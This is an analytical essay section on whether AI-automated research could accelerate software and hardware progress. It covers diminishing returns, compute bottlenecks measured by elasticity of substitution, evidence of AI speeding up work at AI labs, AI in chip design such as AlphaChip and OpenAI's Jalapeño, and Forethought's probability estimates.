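Software growth falls below its old rate after about ten months, when software is ten times as efficient as at the start. Hardware growth stays above its old rate for 12 years, by which time chips are 100,000 times as good. A bigger jump would hardly lengthen these periods, because even after an infinite jump, growth would return to its old rate, g₀, within 1/(βg₀) years. That limit is 11 months for software and 13.5 years for hardware. But a bigger jump would make the technology improve more in that time. After a hundredfold jump, software would be 100 times as efficient when growth returned to its old rate.

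In the software baseline, researchers have to triple their total input every year to keep growth at 110%. Their input passes the tenfold level after about two years, and their software overtakes the accelerated version after 3.3 years. In the hardware baseline, increasing research input by less than 8% a year is enough to keep growth steady, and hardware takes about 49 years to catch up with the accelerated version.

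For hardware, other limits would probably matter well before then. Forethought reports that experts see the current type of chip approaching fundamental physical limits. The idea production function leaves out such limits. Ord notes that the form economists usually choose for diminishing returns can slow technological progress but never stop it. Cunningham and colleagues give an example of a limit in software, where code that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two.

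Because of this decay, a single rise in research input would not sustain the growth rate in one of Jones's more optimistic examples. He argues that AI would matter a great deal even if it raised productivity growth only from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, because after 150 years living standards would be nearly 50 times as high as today, rather than about 15 times. Jones himself says the evidence suggests that a surge in AI's abilities would speed up economic growth more at first than later. To keep growth at 2.6% for 150 years, research input would have to grow faster too.

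### A cap on the growth rate

Some steps in research take a minimum amount of time, however many AI researchers are available. For example, a lab may have to finish training one AI model before that model can help design the next. If every round of improvement took at least a month and made software 20% more efficient, software could become at most 8.9 times as efficient in a year. The growth rate would have a maximum, but technology growing at that rate would still improve exponentially without limit.

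Ord thinks each round of improvement probably has a minimum length. New scaffolding (the software around an AI model that lets it use tools and check its work) may take only seconds to design, better methods for training a model take months, and a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. He thinks the fastest of these loops would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. In one path he describes, growth accelerates as AI replaces slower human researchers, settles at a high exponential rate, and then slows as the technology approaches its limits.

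The middle part of this path requires each round to improve technology by the same percentage. If each round adds only the same absolute amount, progress is linear. If ideas become harder to find, research input has to keep growing to maintain that percentage. A minimum time per round sets an upper limit on the growth rate, but the actual rate can be much lower.

The kind of cap makes a large difference. After one year, software would be 12 times as efficient if research input jumped tenfold and then stayed constant, but about 60,000 times as efficient if the growth rate stayed at ten times its old value.

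### A cap that rises with the scarce input

The supply of the scarce input is often already growing. If research equipment grows at a rate g_K and AI labour is unlimited, the cap on research input also grows at g_K, and technology grows in the long run at λg_K/β. Inputs to AI research have recently grown very fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total supply of AI chips, measured by computing power, grows about 3.3-fold a year.

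Suppose that unlimited AI labour makes software research ten times as fast, and that chips for experiments are the scarce input and continue to triple every year. With λ and β equal to 1, software's growth rate falls from 1,100% a year to 157% after one year and 122% after two, before settling at its old rate of 110%. But the software remains about ten times as good as it would have been, a lead of about two years. Under the same assumptions, but with research equipment growing at the baseline's 7.4% a year, hardware eventually becomes 100,000 times as good as it would have been, a lead of 31 years at the old rate of progress.

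*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) states that in growth models of this kind, greater research effort raises the long-run level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. For software to keep growing ten times as fast, the scarce input would also have to grow ten times as fast. If that input is chips, a richer economy may be able to build them more quickly. If it is human researchers, their number can grow quickly for a while as AI companies hire people from elsewhere, but eventually it depends on population.

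Research can also raise the ceiling on its own rate of progress. In Trammell's model, useful research input is limited either by researchers and equipment or by the tools for dividing up their work and combining the results, whichever is scarcer. In his example, engineers at a robot factory cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, however many join the team, because they have to design, install and test each change. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once. Faster chips would similarly shorten experiments in which each calculation has to wait for the previous one.

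If these tools improve as quickly as the supply of AI researchers grows, they never hold research back. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, growth can still become explosive, only later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how quickly such tools improve. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far the limit moves. The experiment would have to separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of the problem, because both make extra research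 effort look less productive.

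## How far computing power limits software research

Computing power for experiments is the input most likely to stay scarce in software research. Reasoning alone rarely shows whether a change to how a model learns will work, so someone has to train one model with the change and one without it, and compare them. Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips for experiments and each comparison occupies 100 of them for a week. The lab can finish at most 100 comparisons a week, however many researchers it has. Better software lets the lab run more AI researchers but doesn't give it more chips. The AI researchers also run on chips, so adding more of them may leave fewer chips for experiments.

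In 2023, Davidson lowered his probability of a self-sustaining acceleration in software from about 85% to about 70% to account for the limit on experiments. He also shortened the time he expected the acceleration to last. Epoch AI later argued that the limit was much tighter.

### The case for a cap

In the informal argument, as Forethought presents it, AI researchers could make somewhat better use of the chips they have for experiments, but beyond that point the pace of progress depends on the number of chips. Since ideas also get harder to find, progress on a fixed stock of chips then slows down.

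Epoch AI described this limit using the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour. It borrowed Oberfield and Raval's early estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing and concluded that a software acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, was unsure how Epoch AI had reached the tenfold figure, but he reconstructed the argument with a CES function in which chips and labour have equal weight. The table uses the same function, with several values of σ, to show how much faster software research goes when AI labour grows and the stock of chips does not, with λ at 1 and before ideas become harder to find.

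| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 316 | No cap |

Economists' estimates for other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which gives caps between roughly 2 and 100.

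In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out how the conditions for explosive software growth depend on σ. They assume that AI systems can fully replace human AI researchers and that only software improves. If σ is above 1, growth is explosive when r is above 1. If σ equals 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1, so with equal weights r has to be above 2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects published estimates of r with central values from about 0.8 to 4, on both sides of that threshold. If σ is below 1, explosive growth requires β to be negative, meaning that improvements become easier as software advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

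Their condition describes what happens eventually. A σ slightly below 1 rules out growth towards infinity, but research can still become hundreds of times faster first, as the table shows.

### Cheaper experiments

Davidson replies that the essential input is experiments, and that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each one needs. When software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many AI researchers and train twice as many test models of a given ability. In the notation used here, research input becomes F(A·K, A·C₀), where K is the stock of chips for experiments and C₀ is the AI labour available at the start. With constant returns to scale, this equals A·F(K, C₀), so research input rises in proportion to A whatever the value of σ. Explosive growth again requires only that r be above 1.

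The reply fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest models. They may have to be, because some methods that help a small model do nothing for a large one. If a convincing test needs 1% of the computing power used to train the latest model, the number of tests the company can run depends on the ratio of the computing power it has for research to the computing power it uses for training. More efficient algorithms do not change that ratio.

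Davidson answers this objection by suggesting that researchers may learn to predict the behaviour of large models from smaller and smaller tests. He also argues from past progress. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell. If these experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero. It is weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because estimates of the yearly improvement in algorithms range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, and a moderate slowdown could go unnoticed within that range.

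### Better researchers and better choices

The caps in the table also seem too low to Davidson. At σ = 0.5, trillions of superintelligent researchers could only double the pace of software progress. With equal weights the formula is symmetric, so unlimited chips would also only double what today's researchers achieve. Davidson considers any cap below 10 on the gain from extra labour implausible, and has doubts about caps below 30. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as testing ideas on smaller models, stopping failing experiments early, tuning every part of the software and choosing better ideas. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent to most of these, which is a reason to expect more substitution in AI research than in manufacturing. But nobody has measured the cap, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe it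 is low.

Economic estimates of σ also come from changes in the number of workers, whereas AI researchers may become smarter and faster. Forethought cites a survey that asked AI researchers to guess how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times, with no additional chips. That is slightly above the cap of 5.7 for σ = 0.71, though only eight researchers took part.

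Another reply is that estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods. As a possible explanation, Davidson cites Charles Jones's hypothesis that a firm with a sudden surplus of workers cannot use them well at first, but later develops methods that suit its new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests that AI researchers who think very fast could reorganise their work in days or weeks. However, some of that reorganisation would need its own experiments, which could run only as fast as the chips allow.

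Davidson adds that AI can be improved in several ways, including better scaffolding and AI-generated training data. A company needs only one of them to avoid the bottleneck. In principle, AI workers could do an experiment's arithmetic themselves, replacing chips with labour completely. He does not think this is practical, and since AI workers run on chips, it would use far more computing power than the experiment itself.

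He concludes that σ for software research probably lies between 0.83 and 1. He thinks differences within this range hardly matter until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests that they matter sooner, since a thousandfold increase in AI labour makes research 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if it is 1. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone will raise effective training compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) at least 100,000-fold in less than a year. In 2023 he gave a 70% chance to a less demanding event, so the two figures do not show how far he changed his mind.

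### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly, from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their data run from 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and computing power for a given amount of research. With w for the wage and p for the price of computing power, a CES function then implies:

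ln(K/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/p)

If labour becomes ten times as expensive relative to computing power, companies use about 380 times as much computing power per employee when σ is 2.58, and the same amount as before when σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu estimate two versions of this equation. The first uses the amount of computing power and gives a σ of 2.58. Computing power and researchers look like good substitutes in this version because companies bought much more computing power per employee as the price of a calculation fell steeply relative to wages. The second version uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its computing power for research divided by its computing power for training. It gives a σ of −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without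 extra experiments. Models grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies kept paying for the experiments, which suggests that staff could not replace them.

Changes to the sample and the method give these results:

| Data and method | σ, computing power | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
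| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the robustness checks as similar in kind to the main results, but the estimate of 0.89 is on the other side of 1. With equal weights, it implies a cap of roughly 300 times the current pace. It is only about one standard error below 1, so it is also compatible with no cap.

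The data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption weakens the frontier-experiments version most because, as they acknowledge, it makes the number of such experiments constant. Their staff numbers include people who do no research. They filled gaps in the wage data from job advertisements and salary websites, and they guessed which chips each company was using. They also treat all researchers as equally able, so their estimates do not address Davidson's point about cleverer researchers.

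Their one argument against the version with the higher σ is that, if computing power were the right input, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, yet the estimate changed completely. But in their data, research computing is just training computing divided by three. Any error in the training figures therefore enters both sides of the second equation, and since training runs grew as computing became cheaper, such errors can push the estimated σ down to zero or below. The two results mainly show how much the estimate of σ depends on whether small experiments are informative.

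No later study has settled this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a σ of 0.61 from an earlier Epoch AI model, with a range from 0 to 0.83, and makes no new estimate. Software progress sustains its own acceleration in 49% of the paper's simulations. Uncertainty about σ accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty about whether that happens, compared with 45% for the rate of improvement in efficiency. However, the paper models only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power for their experiments, so the 2% figure doesn't show that the bottleneck is unimportant.

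### Saving experimental computing power

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI systems can get more out of each experiment. They used eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The AI system being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, which was the same in every run, ran the experiments. Each run was limited to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent under the same limits, and compared the AI systems with the best human attempt at each problem.

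The main measure is a multiplier for the computing power that an AI system saves. If the expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score and the AI system reaches it in 20, the system's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since.

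In the CES function, a multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect as 2.3 times as many chips for experiments, so it raises the cap on research by the same factor but does not remove it. The saving is in time on a single chip, and a company that runs thousands of chips in parallel might save more or less.

The AI systems' final scores have improved more slowly. Relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Scores may improve little in the last hours of a run, in which case a small advantage in quality corresponds to a large saving in computing power. The saving matters more for research that aims at a known target, but the final score may be the better guide for research that aims to go beyond what anyone has achieved.

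One of the TasteVal experiments comes close to testing directly whether AI labour can substitute for computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until either it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) or the current experiment had finished. This added AI labour while the chip budget stayed the same. The system used experimental computing about 1.38 times as efficiently, but total cost rose 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18. It includes 1, so the true effect could be zero.

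They also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments, since a researcher who can predict a result does not have to run the experiment. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from simply repeating the previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by late 2030.

The problems were deliberately easy to score, unlike much frontier research. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the test on four of the problems without letting the AI systems see how they would be scored. The multipliers fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The tests also left out the choice of which problems to work on. The researchers found no component new to the literature in 540 AI solutions, but the human experts did not produce one either, so this may reflect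 the short budget as much as the limits of AI.

### The pace of progress at AI companies

Saving computing power on small problems does not necessarily make a whole company faster. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model, found that AI was automating some parts of the work but found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and Google DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

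The share of code that AI writes measures tasks done, while the capability index measures the pace of progress. The share can rise without the pace increasing if writing code was never what held research back. But as with statistical software in economics, a steady pace does not prove that the tool contributed nothing.

Thomas Kwa, of the AI testing organisation METR, has argued that growth in the volume of code can indicate whether the rest of researchers' work has also become faster. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding, and the other half of their work was a strict bottleneck. If coding became instant, they could do at most twice as much of the other work, so they could use at most twice as much code. A larger increase in useful code would mean that the other work had become faster too. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and the inference fails if much of the new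 code has little value.

A month after the Argon report, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more positive about AI's contribution. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran by itself. AI may have helped more with the later models than with Argon, or he may have counted help with individual parts of the work, which the October report did not consider an overall acceleration. Release frequency is also a poor measure of progress, since several releases can share the same advance.

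The evidence for a faster pace is better at Anthropic. METR staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks and estimated that it was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities.

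METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The benchmarks also consist mostly of well-defined tasks.

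Anthropic's own public estimate was slightly lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company's August report, which said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of that report.

### What a doubled pace implies about σ

If computing power limits research, researchers' work has to speed up by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026) estimates the required speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on both software and training computing. If training computing keeps growing at its old rate and accounts for between a third and a half of progress, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra widens this range to 2–3 because the size of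 the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and that σ is 1, so labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so she puts the current figure at perhaps 10. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models.

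The required speed-up in labour depends on σ. With equal weights, and before allowing for harder ideas, the CES function gives:

| σ | Labour needed for software research to go twice as fast | Three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Unlimited | Impossible |
| 0.71 | 5.2 times | 22 times |
| 0.83 | 4.5 times | 12 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 9 times |

In principle, one could calculate σ from the speed-ups in labour and software progress, but both figures are currently too uncertain. If labour goes 12 times as fast, software research should go 2.6 times as fast at σ = 0.71 and 3.5 times as fast at σ = 1, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. The staff figure is also self-reported, and the weights are assumed. At σ = 0.5, software research should go only 1.8 times as fast, so Cotra's range of 2–3 is evidence against very strong bottlenecks if software progress has accelerated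 as much as she infers.

Larger speed-ups in labour would be more informative, because with a hundred times the labour the predictions for σ = 0.71 and σ = 1 are 3.9 and 10. The comparison would also have to hold computing power fixed or correct for its growth. AI companies have been adding chips every year, so a company whose researchers speed up may also be running more experiments because it has bought more hardware.

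## How far factories, equipment and time limit hardware research

A company can copy better software onto all its chips within days, but better chips have to be manufactured. The supply of computing power depends on three activities. Chip designers, at companies such as Nvidia and AMD, decide what circuits a chip contains and where they go. Process researchers, at manufacturers such as TSMC and equipment makers such as ASML, look for ways to shrink transistors and produce fewer faulty chips. Chip manufacturers build and run the factories, called fabs, that produce the chips. Design and process research improve technology, so a bottleneck in either limits the yearly rate of progress. Production is investment that adds to the stock of chips.

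Let A be the computation that each new chip can perform, N the number of chips that fabs make in a year, S the installed computing power and δ the share of it that owners retire each year. Computing power then grows by:

Ṡ = A·N − δS

Better designs raise A and new fabs raise N. Process research can raise both, since smaller transistors allow more computation per chip and a lower fault rate gives more working chips from the same fab. AI labour depends on S, which responds to all of these with a delay. Suppose the stock of chips doubles every year, and fabs switch overnight to a design that performs twice as much computation. If nobody retires old chips, the new ones make up 29% of the stock after six months, 50% after one year and 75% after two. Total computing power is 1.29, 1.5 and 1.75 times what the old design would have given. If the stock grew by 20% a year, the new chips would make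 up only 17% after one year. Faster growth in production therefore also brings the benefits of research sooner.

### Where AI labour saves time

| Activity | Work that AI labour can speed up | What still needs machines, materials or waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Writing design code, layout, simulation, verification | Computers for simulation; making and testing the first chips |
| Process research | Modelling materials, planning experiments, analysing measurements | Test wafers; building and installing new lithography machines |
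| Chip production | Planning plants, scheduling work, diagnosing faults | Construction, machinery and electricity; learning on the production line |

Chip design is the part of hardware research most like software research. Engineers describe the circuits in code, lay them out, simulate them and verify that the design meets its specification. They do all of this on computers before tape-out, when the finished design goes to the fab. Verification matters more than testing does in most software, because fixing a mistake after tape-out can require another round of manufacturing.

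Process researchers must test their ideas on real wafers, the silicon discs from which fabs cut chips. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and a change to one step can cause faults that appear only at the end. AI can choose better experiments and learn more from each one, but the wafers still have to pass through the machines. Production lines have a similar limit. Manufacturers raise the share of working chips by making many wafers, finding the causes of defects and adjusting the equipment, so faster diagnosis helps only while they have wafers to examine.

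*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) roughly estimates that fabs can start making a new chip design within weeks, while fitting new manufacturing technology into existing fabs takes months and building new fabs takes years. Results from process research can take longer to put into production than new chip designs because they may require new machines. For example, when ASML improves its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto wafers, it has to build the new machines and install them in fabs before anyone can make chips with them.

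They also estimate that doubling the stock of AI chips would take about 12 months, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about once a year. Revenue only loosely tracks the number of chips sold, since it also rises when Nvidia charges more per chip. A company could equip its largest training runs sooner by giving them a larger share of the new chips.

Automation may also reach hardware research later than software research. Much of the knowledge in chip companies passes from experienced researchers to apprentices, so AI companies have little of it to train on. The tasks are more varied, and checking an answer may require a physical experiment.

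### AI in chip design

The longest-running public case is AlphaChip, a Google system that decides where a chip's large blocks, such as memory arrays, should go. It places the blocks one at a time and is trained to produce layouts with short wires and little crowding. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as human ones on all key measures. *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a reply by AlphaChip's developers to their critics, reports that 10 of its layouts were used in a Google AI chip whose design was sent for manufacture in 2020, 15 in one from 2021 and 25 in one from 2022.

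Other chip researchers dispute that AlphaChip is better than older methods. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared it with layouts by human experts and with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and gradually stops accepting those that make the layout worse. Both did better than AlphaChip, and annealing needed far less computing power. AlphaChip's developers had objected that an earlier version of the study used older chip technology, gave the system too little computing power and did not first train it on other layouts. The updated version adds 7-nanometre designs, trains for twice the suggested number of rounds, tests the pretrained model that Google released, and reaches the same conclusion.

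Google's use of AlphaChip's layouts in real chips shows that its engineers found them good enough, not that they beat every alternative. The public tests do not rule out that Google's internal version does better on Google's own chips, and as of November 2025, Google had not released all the data and code needed to check. Placing blocks is also only one step in designing a chip. The developers write in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Google's chip team took a long time to trust the layouts, even after AlphaChip was scoring better than human experts, because the team had to avoid unnecessary risks with a chip. Faster AI does not automatically shorten that kind of delay.

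By 2026, companies were reporting that AI shortened whole stages of design. *Former Apple Chip Architect Says AI Cuts Months From Early CPU Design* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the processor company Nuvacore has cut early research on a new processor from 7–12 months to 2–3. Nuvacore's first processor is still in development. According to *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026), OpenAI's models improved the power, performance and area of AMD's design and reportedly cut a year of development to less than five months. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its models had also made "expert-level design improvements" to its own chip.

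If AMD's entire 14% became extra computation per dollar, it would equal about four months of progress at the 37% yearly growth rate assumed in the earlier hardware example.

Suppliers of design tools report larger speed-ups for narrower tasks. Futurum Group's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* describes an AI agent that Synopsys claims produces verified design code up to 50 times as fast. Synopsys also claims to simulate circuits 18 times as fast, but that gain comes from running the simulation on graphics chips. The 50-fold figure is a best case, and the suppliers have an interest in reporting high figures. Part of any gain goes into harder designs. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) note in *The EDA Primer* that each new manufacturing process adds design rules and restrictions, which raises the cost of designing a chip.

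### OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is meant for running AI models rather than training them. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that designing the chip had taken nine months, with help from the company's own models. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the team's first hiring to tape-out, which they still consider extremely fast.

How much of that speed came from AI is uncertain, because nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison. According to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, the companies said only that AI sped up parts of the design and optimisation. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI accelerates chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and a very skilled team. Broadcom also contributed its experience in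 connecting chips.

Shan and colleagues date the start of design work to the middle of 2024, which puts tape-out around October or November 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI was testing the chip in June 2026 and planned to use it for customers' queries later in the year. In August OpenAI still had only engineering samples. Even on the planned schedule, the chip would start useful work about a year after its design was finished.

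That delay also reduces the value of a good design. Jalapeño did more work per unit of electricity than any Nvidia, AMD or Google chip that Shan and colleagues had tested, although OpenAI supplied the figures and Shan's team checked only some of the runs in person. But the team considers Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the fairer comparison, and those were already starting to reach customers in August.

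### A 24-month chip generation

Suppose that a new generation of chips takes 24 months, 9 for design and 15 for everything after it. If AI made design instantaneous, the cycle would fall to 15 months, so new generations would arrive 24/15 = 1.6 times as often. The table shows other cases.

| Design time | Time after design | Whole cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 15 months | 24 months | 1 |
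| 3.75 months (2.4 times as fast) | 15 months | 18.75 months | 1.28 |
| 5 days (50 times as fast) | 15 months | 15.2 months | 1.58 |
| None | 15 months | 15 months | 1.6 |
| None | 7.5 months | 7.5 months | 3.2 |
| None | 2.4 months | 2.4 months | 10 |

The second row uses the speed-up that AMD reported, and the third applies Synopsys's best case to all design work. Once design is 50 times as fast, speeding it up further saves only a few days per generation. The hundredfold speed-up that Davidson guessed in 2023 for hardware research would require a complete cycle, including manufacturing, to take about one week.

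Jalapeño's schedule is close to the example, with nine months of design and about a year after it. If design had been instantaneous, the project would have been about 1.75 times as fast. If all 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out had been instantaneous, it would have been 2.3 times as fast. The speedup therefore depends on how much of the preparation AI can also do.

Hardware progress could speed up by a factor of more than 1.6, because abundant AI labour could make each generation of chips a bigger improvement as well as finishing it sooner. At 37% a year, continuously compounded, chips become about 2.1 times as good in 24 months. If AI made every generation 14% better than that and cut the cycle to 15 months, progress would be 1.9 times as fast as before.

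Companies can also overlap generations. With enough designers, a company could start a new chip every six months, even if each took two years to reach customers. Each design would then rely on older evidence about how earlier chips performed, and every extra chip would need its own test wafers and fab time. The calculation in the table applies best when engineers need one generation before they can finish the next. The feedback from chips to AI research meets this condition, because AI systems cannot run on chips that do not exist yet.

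### Forethought's estimates for chip technology

Davidson and colleagues at Forethought consider a scenario in which AI does all the cognitive research work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. They put the chance at about 65% that improvements in chip technology alone, which they define as covering both design and process research, would then sustain accelerating AI progress. This estimate leaves out human obstacles such as regulation and war, so they consider the overall probability lower.

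Davidson and colleagues' main evidence is the historical return to hardware research, which is about 5, far above the 1 that acceleration requires. But that figure includes the contribution of laboratories and equipment as well as researchers' thinking, and AI would directly increase only the thinking. They accept that this lowers the return but think it probably stays above 1.

Whether acceleration continues depends on how easily AI labour can substitute for equipment, which σ measures. If equipment and AI labour start with equal weight, only AI labour grows and the return to all inputs is 5, acceleration continues as long as 1% more AI labour raises research input by more than 0.2%. With the CES function, acceleration stops when AI labour reaches 4 times its starting level at σ = 0.5, 32 times at σ = 0.71 and about 1,000 times at σ = 0.83, but it never stops at σ = 1. Nobody has estimated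 σ for chip research, and it could be lower for process research than for design.

Manufacturing delays affect how fast growth accelerates more than whether it does. For example, suppose each generation of chips takes 15 months and replaces all earlier chips, and the return to AI labour is 2. Once most of the research to date has been done with the latest generation, each generation brings about twice as many doublings as the one before. If three generations bring one, two and four doublings, chips become 128 times as good in three and three-quarter years. The delays make growth accelerate in steps and prevent it from becoming infinite at a finite date, which happens in equations without delays.

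Physical limits could end this sequence early. Davidson and colleagues estimate that current types of chip can become only about 100 times as good, which is less than the example's three generations would require. They estimate a limit of about a million times for conventional computing of any kind, based on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further. But improving chips more than 100-fold would require a different technology and probably new factory equipment, so the delays could lengthen just as design became very fast.

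### Forethought's estimates for chip production

Davidson and colleagues are more confident about chip production, giving it about an 80% chance of sustaining acceleration on its own if robots did all the work, including mining, transport and construction. If robots can build everything needed to make chips and more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots then raises the return above one.

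The argument requires every important input to double. If inputs with a tenth of the total weight, such as land or minerals, could not grow, doubling the rest would raise output only 1.87-fold at σ = 1. Robots would have to become about 7% more productive with each doubling to make up the difference. Davidson and colleagues argue that innovation has historically more than compensated for scarce raw materials. They estimate that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold before it ran short of energy available on Earth, so this limit is more distant than the one on current chip technology.

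Construction time is the more immediate obstacle. In the earlier example of an economy with abundant AI labour, capital grew by 21% a year, assuming that investment became useful at once. If everything took three years to build, and investors paid at the start, the same saving rate would give growth of about 13% a year. Capital would still grow exponentially, because builders could start more projects at the same time.

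Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% when software and chip technology improve together, and about 90% when chip production also increases. In their gradual scenario, the delays mean that the combined process starts at roughly the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later.

They expect AI to shorten the delays as it improves. The faster parts of the work get automated first, and the resulting AI systems can look for quicker ways to do the rest. Fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brain matter, in days, which suggests that physics does not require computing hardware to take years to make. But a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software, and factories may need more time to make hardware that can. AI systems could take only an afternoon to plan a faster way to build a fab, but testing the plan would still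 require a construction project.

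## How faster research turns into economic growth

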